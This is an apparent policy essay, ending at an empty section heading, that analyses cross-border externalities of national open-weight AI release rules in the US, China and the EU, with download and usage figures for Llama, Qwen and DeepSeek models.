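# The cross-border spread of open-weight AI models as an external effect of national release policy

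## Open weights, national release policy and external effects

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced a large language model, Kimi K3. At first it was available only through the company's website, apps and programming interface. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July, and it released them that day on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. A university in Nairobi or a gang of fraudsters in any country could then run the model without asking Moonshot, provided they had enough computers. Moonshot's decision, made in China under Chinese law, thus changed which models people everywhere could run.

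An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer discloses its data or code. Developers in the United States, China, France, South Korea and elsewhere have released such models. A state's national release policy consists of the laws, permissions, subsidies and signals by which it affects whether its developers publish weights. Leaving companies free to publish is also a policy, because the state could restrict them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), for example, cites reports that China is considering export controls on the weights of its most advanced models. These policies also affect people in other countries, who have no vote on them.

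### What a developer gives away

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and produces a prediction of the next word or piece of a word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out more or less random, and training gradually adjusts them until the predictions fit the training text. Engineers call these numbers parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) compares a model's source code to the blueprint of a building and its weights to the furniture, which determines how people use the rooms. The weights are the expensive part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), while copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

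Anyone who has the weights file can also adapt the model, usually by fine-tuning it. This means training the published weights further on a much smaller set of examples and saving the result as a new file, called a derivative model. The examples may be legal drafts, medical notes or text in a language that large developers neglect, but they may also be answers to requests that the original model would refuse. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, so further training can gradually remove them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that a well-meaning user can do this by accident, even with harmless data.

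Hosted access is the main alternative to open weights. The weights stay on the provider's machines, and users send requests over a network. The provider can monitor those requests, cut off a user, or change or withdraw the model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that users risk exposing private material to the provider and being shut out by price or eligibility rules. Access also depends on server capacity. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, records that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions after the Kimi K3 launch because demand exceeded what its servers could handle. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which used models to simulate answers to a Korean survey, contrasts open weights, which a researcher can keep unchanged and rerun indefinitely, with hosted versions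 that may change between runs.

The Open Source AI Definition, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) summarises it, requires the training datasets and code as well as open weights, so that anyone could create a substantially similar system. Most well-known "open source" models fall short of that. Kimi K3 falls short partly because of its licence. Moonshot AI lets anyone copy, alter and sell the model, but a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially if its group takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. The missing training data matter less for effects abroad, because a foreign user can run and fine-tune the model without them, though they are needed to rebuild it or check how Moonshot made it.

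Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. If Moonshot deleted its page on Hugging Face, every existing copy would still work. The company cannot see who runs those copies or for what purpose. If it finds a dangerous flaw, its correction helps only the users who choose to install it, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers can correct it for everyone at once. Licence terms are a poor substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues mention the alleged use of models from the American company Meta for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

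Hardware requirements slow the spread. Loading the whole Kimi K3 model into chip memory takes about twenty data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. Hardware is much less of an obstacle for small models that run on a single computer, and even for large models the obstacle may not last, because the files will still be available when chips are cheaper.

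### Adding up the effects

An external effect, or externality, is a benefit or cost of a decision that falls on parties whose interests the decider does not count. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives the textbook cases. A polluter who ignores the neighbours' medical bills produces too much; a firm that cannot charge everyone who learns from its research does too little of it. With release policy the decider is a state, and the people it may leave out of account live abroad. The net benefit to the world, W, is then

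W = (B₀ − C₀) + Σ (Bᵢ − Cᵢ)

where B₀ and C₀ are the benefits and costs at home and the sum runs over every other country i. A government that cares only about its own residents looks at the first bracket. To such a government, everything under the summation sign is external.

A government can benefit its own citizens by releasing a model and still leave the world as a whole worse off. Suppose its residents gain 10 and lose 2 from the release, while people abroad gain 6 and lose 20. The releasing country is then 8 better off and the rest of the world 14 worse off, which is a net loss of 6 for the world.

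Governments are seldom completely indifferent to foreigners, and Commey's model of release decisions can be adapted to represent partial concern. In that model, a laboratory weighs its profit against only a share χ of the harm from a release, while a social planner counts all of the harm. If the state in the example similarly counts a share χ of the foreign net loss of 14, it releases the AI model whenever 8 − 14χ is above zero, that is, when χ is below four-sevenths. A government that cared half as much about foreigners as about its own people would therefore still release it.

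A government that considers only domestic effects can also make the opposite error and withhold a model that should be released. In another invented example, release brings foreigners gains of 20 and losses of 6 but leaves the home country 2 worse off. Such a government will withhold the model, although release would leave the world 12 better off. The formula does not assume that openness is good or bad.

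Adding up gains and losses across countries does not settle whether a gain in one country can make up for a loss in another, which is a question of fairness. Each gain or loss also has to be measured against what would have happened without the release, which nobody observes.

### Lost sales and other price effects

Some of a release's effects abroad should not be counted at face value in the world total. *On the definition of externality as a missing market* (Berta, 2017) traces the distinction between effects that work through prices and effects that bypass them to the economist Jacob Viner, writing in 1931. If an attacker uses a model to disable a hospital's computers and patients go untreated, that is a real effect. If a foreign AI company has to cut its price from 10 dollars to 4 because a free rival has appeared, it loses 6 dollars on each sale, and its customer keeps those 6 dollars.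 This price effect is a genuine loss to the company and its shareholders, but it is not in itself a loss to the world.

American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* cites an estimate that buyers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by moving from closed to open models. Any part of those savings that would have come out of sellers' profits is a transfer from sellers to buyers, not a net gain.

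Share prices give a rough idea of which companies investors expect to lose from an open-weight release. Taboga compares the days around the Kimi K3 announcement in July 2026 with those after the release of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, in January 2025. The American chipmaker Nvidia lost 17.0% of its value after the R1 release but only 4.6% in the July period. The largest falls in the comparison were in July, at two other Chinese AI developers, Zhipu AI (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%), so much of the price effect seems to have fallen on companies in the releasing country. Taboga does not treat these figures as causal estimates, since both periods fell in an earnings season and the second also saw a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. The July period also ended ten days before the weights came out, so investors were reacting to news of a strong competitor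 and a promise to release its weights. Taboga argues more broadly that open weights redistribute profits within the AI industry rather than eliminate them.

Gains and losses from a price change do not always cancel. A lower price brings in users who would otherwise have gone without, and their gain has no matching loss. A company that loses revenue may cut research that would have benefited others. Transfers between countries also matter to each country, even when the world total is unchanged. If the sellers are American and the buyers Indian, a lower price makes the United States poorer and India richer. Such a loss is enough reason for a government to complain about a foreign release, but it does not show that the release harmed the world as a whole.

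### Spread that a government wants

Governments often want their countries' models to spread abroad, and economists have disagreed about whether an intended effect can be an externality. James Meade's 1973 definition, quoted in the textbook chapter *Theory of externalities* (2012), covers any appreciable benefit or damage to people who were "not fully consenting parties" to the decision. Under this wording, the decider's intentions do not matter. Ezra Mishan, and later William Baumol and Wallace Oates, wanted to limit the word to by-products. In Baumol and Oates's example, a driver deliberately splashes mud over a pedestrian out of dislike, which people would not normally call an externality.

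Berta, who reviews the dispute, describes a case that falls between the two. A manufacturer picks a dirty process because it is cheap. The manufacturer knows about the pollution and in that sense chooses it, but does not aim to cause harm and gives the harm no weight. Most people would readily call that an externality.

Release policy looks much like this once one separates the benefits a government seeks from the harms it ignores. Sharma argues that China does not release open models out of charity. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud business, and the state stands to gain if foreign countries come to rely on Chinese chips and data centres and on the next Chinese release. To the extent that Beijing pursues those returns, it counts them, so they belong in the first bracket of the formula. Beijing also has reason to count a foreign user's own gain as far as it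 comes back as business or influence, and the rest is external. When someone uses the model to attack a foreigner, the victim's losses serve no such purpose. If Beijing gives those losses no weight, they are external, even if officials foresaw them and intended the model to spread. The same test applies to Washington or Paris.

A state might release a model to hurt a rival. The rival's loss would still count in the world total, though the term "external effect" would understate deliberate harm.

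### The weight file as a public good

Economists call a good public if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and if nobody can keep people from using it. A weight file already has the first property, since a copy in Lagos takes nothing away from a copy in Beijing. It gains the second when its developer publishes it. Until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, it could refuse them to anyone. Since then it has had only its licence, which it can enforce only against people it can identify and take to court.

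Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that open models, unlike earlier open software, take substantial resources to run and maintain, which only a few actors can currently provide. Unlike the weights, the chips needed to run a model are rival goods, because one user's job has to wait while another's occupies them. A poor country may therefore receive the weights for free and still be unable to do much with them.

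Failed exclusion also means that nobody can keep the file from people who will misuse it, and a country that never downloads the model can still be harmed by its use elsewhere. The standard remedies for externalities work badly here. Helbling describes two: a tax equal to the harm, which Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, and bargaining between the parties, which Ronald Coase analysed in 1960. No world authority exists to levy such a tax on a state. Bargaining needs clear property rights, cheap negotiation and good information on both sides. But before a model's release, its future victims do not know that it will harm them, and after release the developer has nothing to offer them because it cannot take the file back.

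No price or contract captures the effects of a state's release policy on other countries, so the policy has to be judged by other means. This involves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what the policy causes abroad, compared with what would have happened if the state's developers had kept their weights private. The second is how much of that the state is responsible for, given that some foreigners chose to download the model and others chose to misuse it. Causing large losses does not necessarily make a state responsible for them, since it may have had no way to foresee them. A state can also be reckless in allowing a release that happens to do little damage.

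## How governments permit, encourage or restrict release

Meta did not need government approval to publish the weights of its Llama models, but since 16 October 2026 a Chinese company has had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before publishing one of its largest models. In both cases the company chooses to publish, but the government's involvement differs, and any credit or blame it gets depends on what it did.

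Six steps cover most existing policies.

| Step | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Makes no rule about publishing weights | Most countries |
| Explicit exemption | Regulates AI but leaves published weights out | US export rule of January 2025 |
| Encouragement | Urges developers to publish | US AI Action Plan of July 2025 |
| Subsidy | Pays for training or supplies the computers | Swiss public model Apertus |
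| Licensing | Requires permission before release | China's draft rules of October 2026 |
| Prohibition | Forbids release | China's draft ban on exporting models trained on "core data" |

Support for release grows over the first four steps and gives way to restraint in the last two. Control over individual releases follows a different pattern. A government that only praises open models may learn of a release from the news, whereas one that requires a licence knows about each model in advance and can stop its release. The licensing government therefore plays a larger part in the releases it allows.

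The absence of rules on releasing model weights matters mainly in the few countries whose companies could publish a leading model. An exemption is a more deliberate form of permission, because officials have considered published weights and chosen not to restrict them. When a government subsidizes a developer, its share of responsibility for the release depends on whether the developer could have trained the model without the money and whether publication was a condition of the subsidy.

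### The United States

American export controls rest mainly on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. The regulations do not cover published software or technology, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. This exclusion predates large language models and is the main reason an American developer can put weights on Hugging Face without an export licence, even though people in Russia or Iran may obtain copies.

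The Commerce Department can narrow the exclusion of published information from export controls. In 2020 it kept controls on files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use to make a gun, even after someone has posted them online. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which is part of the department, reported that the evidence did not yet justify restricting model weights. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence so that it could act if the risks grew.

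In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule on the worldwide spread of advanced AI. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (additions or multiplications). Engineers estimate this total as six times the number of parameters the model uses at each step, times the number of word pieces in its training text. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at each step would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 170 trillion word pieces.

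The rule reached beyond American companies. Simpson Thacher (2025), another law firm, gives the example of a Chinese company that trains such a model on chips under American export control. The company would have needed an American licence to transfer the weights to another company inside China, and BIS would have started from a presumption of refusal. As Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) also reported, the rule did not apply to open weights, so the same company could have avoided the licence requirement by releasing the weights openly.

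The exemption had some logic, although it sounds perverse. Commerce also left out closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since blocking their export would achieve little while anyone could download something better. Every stronger open release, from any country, therefore reduced what the United States could usefully control.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and the licence requirement for weights never applied in practice.

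In July 2025 the White House moved from exempting open models to encouraging them. Its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, calls for "a supportive environment for open models" and says they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". The government thus hopes to gain from the spread of American models while leaving the decision, and by implication the responsibility, with companies. Companies such as Meta and OpenAI may well release models for their own commercial reasons, so it is hard to know how many releases the encouragement has produced.

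Public funding is clearer evidence that a government encourages release. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation committed 75 million dollars to help the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, build fully open models for scientists, and publication was part of what it funded. The following month in Switzerland, public institutions developed the model themselves, when two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained and published Apertus. But neither project competes with the largest commercial models, and the releases with the greatest effects abroad have come from companies.

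### The June 2026 directive

According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the US Commerce Department imposed a new kind of export control on 12 June 2026, blocking foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic had not published their weights, so the control applied to hosted access.

Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, calls two parts of the government's reasoning novel. Commerce claimed jurisdiction over an AI model itself, whereas it had previously dealt with weights or source code, and BIS asserted that giving someone access to a model is an export. Under the second claim, a user in Paris who types a question into an American website receives an export, although no file leaves the United States. Commerce also authorised access for specific trusted partners and later lifted the directive.

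As written, the regulations do not cover published software, so the same reasoning would not apply to weights that a company had already posted. For a few weeks, the American government therefore restricted hosted models, which their provider could supervise, and left published ones outside its rules. The capabilities of those particular models may have justified the directive, but as a general approach to risks abroad it is backwards, because published models are harder to control.

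American policy on open weights still centres on the exclusion for published technology. California has added a disclosure law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but does not require them to get permission before release.

Some members of Congress have sought stronger controls. The ENFORCE Act of 2024 would have given the Commerce Department express power to restrict exports of AI systems, but it did not pass. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. This requirement would bring the United States close to licensing, because officials would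 know of a dangerous model before its release and would have to decide what to do about it.

### China before October 2026

For most of the time that Chinese open models were spreading abroad, Beijing encouraged release but let companies decide. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council asked universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and staff achievements. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

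Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that Chinese officials discussed limits on AI exports in closed-door talks in June. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and the companies involved included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models within China. RANE adds that officials considered making theft or leaks of proprietary models an offence under the National Security Law, and that the restrictions might cover both open and closed weights. In July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) described proposals that also covered training data and chip designs.

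The officials had several reasons. RANE mentions that GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. If a government allows such a model to be released, anyone who wants to attack that government's networks can use it too. The research firm Trivium China says Beijing is balancing its models' competitiveness against security risk and controllability, and reads Xi's speech as a sign that China would stay committed to open source under tighter supervision. The October proposal fits that reading fairly well.

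### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export China prohibits or restricts. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), usually called Announcement No. 48, covers 23 technologies in AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. A ministry spokesperson answered questions about the proposal that afternoon, and Xinhua published the full exchange as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Companies would be barred from exporting 14 of the technologies and would need a licence to export the other 26.

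Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out the annex item by item. A large model falls into the restricted class if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The two fixed limits cover different models. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, so a developer can build one with more than 2 trillion parameters while staying well under 10²⁶ operations. The third condition is relative, so a model can leave the restricted class just because competitors overtake it.

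China's draft export rules would cover some models because of their training data, whatever their size. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", two official categories of sensitive information. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Advanced agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, would need a licence if, for example, they can coordinate at least 60 agents at once.

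The ministry named no models. The journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, compared the limits with published figures and found that Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, falls below that limit, but 荣 places it in the global top ten. On those figures, the draft covers most of the models that matter to foreign users.

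Two provisions remove most of the controls' effect on open weights. Technology that is already in the public domain, for example through open-sourcing or academic papers, falls outside the controls. A company that wants to open-source a restricted technology in future would get an automatic licence. The spokesperson described this as "即报即出", roughly "file and export", and said it would basically apply to several kinds of transfer, including joint research abroad. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported the same two provisions.

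Beijing left companies free to release their models in the past, whereas a future release of a restricted model would go through a state approval procedure, even if officials spent no more than a minute on it. The result looks the same to a user in Jakarta who downloads the file, but the difference matters for Beijing. Automatic approval is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice than a case-by-case decision, but a government that sets up an approval procedure and keeps letting models through has still chosen to do so. How much control the procedure gives the government depends on whether officials ever refuse a release.

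The automatic licence is for restricted technologies. Companies could not use it to publish models trained on core data, because exporting those models would be banned.

### Services stay free, transfers do not

According to the spokesperson, the controls apply only when restricted technology moves from China to another country. They do not apply when a foreigner uses a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, because the weights stay where they are. Installing the same model on a customer's servers abroad is an export. A Chinese company can get an automatic licence to install it on its own overseas cloud, where the ministry regards the risk as more controllable. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that DeepSeek was already operating abroad before the new approvals, since foreigners were using its models.

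The Chinese draft would control the movement of the technology but not the service, which is nearly the reverse of the American directive of June, under which access itself counted as an export. Both approaches leave published weights almost unrestricted, and the Chinese draft may even give companies a reason to publish. A company with a large unpublished model would need a licence to install it for a customer in Brazil. If the company published the weights first, the model would enter the public domain and the controls would no longer apply. It is unclear whether many companies would publish a model to avoid licensing, since they would also be giving it to competitors.

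In explaining the controls, the spokesperson warned that non-state or malicious actors who obtained AI-driven malicious code technology could endanger both China's national security and the common security of humanity. If officials mean this, Beijing gives some weight to harm to foreigners, at least for this kind of technology. The ministry also described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, while AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presented it as a move in the competition with Washington. The text is compatible with both accounts, and a government's stated reasons are poor evidence of how much weight it gives to different interests.

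The spokesperson promised extra support for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China has promoted. Such a preference works for training, unpublished technology and help with installation, but not for open weights, which non-members can download at the same time as members.

### Registration and what followed

The licence rules were only a proposal in October, but one part of Announcement No. 48 took effect on publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the Ministry of Commerce before it exports a listed technology. This applies when the company transfers ownership to a foreign party, licenses the technology for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, and whenever the ministry demands it. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

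The registration form has fields for the technology's recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price. These suit a contract with one customer, but an open release has no particular recipient and no price. Beijing therefore learns from registration which model is leaving and who is releasing it, but nothing useful about where it will go. Token Runner stresses that registration is not a licence.

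MiniMax complied quickly. Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) carries the company's 23 October notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, in which MiniMax reported completing the registration required to open-source several models and license them overseas, including some not yet released. The evidence that DeepSeek has complied is weaker. ChinaTechNews traces the claim to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters.

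These registrations change the Chinese state's role in open releases. When MiniMax published a model in 2025, the state allowed it by not intervening. If the company publishes one of its registered models in 2027, the ministry will have known of it beforehand and had the chance to object. That is less than ordering or paying for the release, but it makes it harder for Beijing to treat the release as a private matter.

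The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Token Runner found no amended draft or final catalogue on the ministry's pages on 28 October, so the limits of 10²⁶ operations and 2 trillion parameters, and the promise of automatic licences, are still proposals. The registration duty continues until a revised catalogue takes effect.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on companies that release their models openly. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must normally write technical documentation and give information to the businesses that build on the model. The Act waives both duties if the company publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The company must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its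 training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

Not every open-weight model qualifies. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission excluded models whose licences allow only non-commercial use or require some users to obtain a separate commercial licence. Kimi K3 probably would not qualify, because its licence requires large sellers of model access to sign an agreement with Moonshot.

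The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the limit in the Chinese draft. Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply whether or not the weights are open, though protection against theft seems odd for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish.

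The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to its risk. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which puts it above the EU's limit of 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was based, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of those numbers by six gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, a third of the limit, although DeepSeek reported better results for V3 than for Llama on most of its tests. The European Commission can designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk if other evidence shows comparable abilities.

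Under the Act, a developer can publish a model without a licence or prior approval from the Commission, so a European release remains mainly the developer's decision, subject to conditions. The Act also covers companies outside the EU that make models available there, including by public download. The EU can therefore set terms for a Chinese or American release, which most receiving countries cannot do. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though a recall of open weights cannot remove copies that have already been downloaded.

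### Countries on the receiving end

Receiving countries have mostly restricted the use of Chinese AI in government. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in February 2025, and Taiwan told its public agencies not to use them. Italy's data protection authority had already ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The main worry was that DeepSeek's app and website send what users type to China.

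That worry does not apply to the weights, because a hospital in Sydney that runs a DeepSeek model on its own computers need not send anything to DeepSeek. The hospital may have other concerns, such as hidden behaviour or political bias in the model, but blocking the app does not address them. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) advise governments to base policy on a detailed understanding of how people deploy Chinese models. A ban that does not distinguish the app from the weights can stop harmless uses while missing the ones that worry the government.

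American legislators have proposed wider measures. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would require a federal council to list AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would bar federal agencies from buying or using it, with some exceptions. Senator Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Under a broad reading, downloading DeepSeek's weights in the United States would count as importing them. The procurement bill would be fairly easy to enforce because agencies keep records of what they buy, but enforcing the import ban against private users would require finding the files on their computers.

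Trivium China notes that after Kimi K3 came out, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Sanctions could cut a Chinese developer off from American customers, banks and cloud companies. Their effect on the weights is less certain, because the main American sanctions statute protects the import and export of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that clause in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and the developer's American users could argue that a published weights file deserves the same protection.

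All these measures reduce a country's own use of a foreign model but do little about misuse of it elsewhere.

### What export law can reach after publication

Governments struggled to control the spread of software across borders before open-weight models existed. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad, although American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. Convicting him would not have removed the copies that people abroad already had.

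Export law imposes a duty on someone at the moment of transfer. Officials can intervene each time a closed model passes from a known seller to a known buyer. With open weights, they can intervene only before the first upload, so any licence requirement must apply by then. American and Chinese export rules both reflect this limit by excluding published technology.

After a model's release, a government can still forbid the developer to publish the next version, supply unpublished training code or help foreign customers install the model. It can also order a company on its territory to take down a download page. Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government has some power over the main repository, even for Chinese models. But Alibaba runs its own repository, ModelScope, and users can pass files directly to one another. A takedown makes a model harder to find, which may hinder careless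 users but is much less of an obstacle to determined ones.

Governments can control companies and staff more easily than files. 荣 recounts the case of Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for 2 to 2.5 billion dollars. In April 2026 China's planning agency prohibited the deal, and in August Manus announced that it would stay independent. Beijing could undo the agreed sale because it could still pressure the owners and block the company's transfer.

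If a government discovers a danger a month after a model's weights are published, it can only stop the developer from making matters worse and warn other countries about the copies already in circulation.

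## How far Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen have spread

Nobody keeps a record of the copies in circulation, so researchers measure uptake through download requests, new models built on existing ones, text processed by companies that host open models, and scientific papers. On most of these measures, Meta's Llama led in 2024, and Chinese models, especially Alibaba's Qwen, have led since the summer of 2025. The size of the lead depends heavily on the method, and few of the figures show which country the users were in.

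### What the counts include and miss

Most download figures come from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) defines a download as any request to the site for a model's files, whether from a person or a program. A large model consists of many files, so counting every request could count a single copy dozens of times. To avoid this, Hugging Face counts only requests for selected files (Friedman, *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*).

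Download counts can understate or overstate how much a model is used. A bank may download a model once and install it on a thousand servers, and a cloud company may keep its own copy and serve it to thousands of customers. Hugging Face's figures also leave out downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's repository. Automated software tests can inflate the counts, because each test may download the same model again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose tests keep downloading OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses.

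Derivative models are better evidence that someone has worked with a model. People who upload an adapted model to Hugging Face can name its parent in a tag, and Lambert and Brand count those tags. They leave out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to another file format for use on a home computer. Even so, a jump in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 turned out to be mostly spam. The bigger problem is probably that the count misses much business use, because a company that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts or patient records has no reason to upload the result.

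Token counts come closer to actual use. Tokens are the word pieces that a model reads and writes, and OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models run by many companies, records how many each model processes. It gave Lambert and Brand monthly totals for the ten most used open models. However, OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and a developer with no model in the month's top ten counts as zero. *Economies of Open Intelligence* does not use the data, partly because it favours models that customers cannot easily reach in other ways. The counts also measure hosted access, and if DeepSeek's own servers answer a request, the customer could have had the same service without published weights.

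Figures on deployments, meaning models in use at companies and public services, would be the most useful but are the scarcest. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙) reports that open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel, a cloud platform for web developers, in June 2026. Hugging Face (2026) reports that more than 30% of the 500 largest American companies have verified accounts on its site, but an account does not show which models a company runs, if any.

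### From Llama to Qwen

Lambert and Brand followed about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026 and assigned each to the United States, China or Europe by its developer's headquarters. Europe led at first. In December 2023 the French company Mistral accounted for 57% of new derivatives, thanks to two early models.

Meta took the lead with Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August, and in January 2025 it processed 37.4% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter. Its lead in total downloads was largest in the first quarter of 2025. By then, developers starting new projects were already moving to Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba had released in September 2024. Downloads seem to lag derivatives by some months, so a model family's download lead can peak after developers have started choosing another family for new projects.

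DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. In June 2025 the two models together processed up to 75.6% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter. Few people have the hardware to run DeepSeek's main models, so its download total was much more modest, at 128 million by January 2026, just ahead of Mistral's. R1 may have had a larger effect on other developers. Hugging Face reports that Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs eight- or ninefold.

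Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the Chinese total rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion and the American total from 177 million to 723 million. European models had been downloaded 163 million times by March 2026. China's share of new derivatives also rose, reaching 70% in February 2026, and its share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the fourteen months to January 2026.

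Most of the Chinese lead in downloads comes from Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, when each had about 325 million downloads, and six months later it had 942 million to Llama's 476 million. The other Chinese developers in the data had about 210 million combined, less than half of Llama's total. Qwen also accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, compared with 11% for Meta. If Alibaba had kept its models private and nothing else had changed, American models would still have been well ahead in downloads.

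Llama's decline looks steepest on OpenRouter, where its recorded share had fallen to zero by August 2025 because no Llama model was in the monthly top ten. People kept downloading older Llama models, and by May 2026 the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, then almost two years old, had 152 million downloads, more than any other model of about that size. Developers who have built a product around a model often have little reason to replace it.

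Positions on OpenRouter change much faster. The phone maker Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and within a month it had 27.2% of open-model tokens, although it had few downloads. By July 2026 the six most popular models on the service were all from Chinese developers, according to 龙, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in seventh place. That ranking includes closed models, so Chinese developers were ahead of the American companies that sell only hosted access, at least among OpenRouter customers.

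### Hugging Face's counts for 2026

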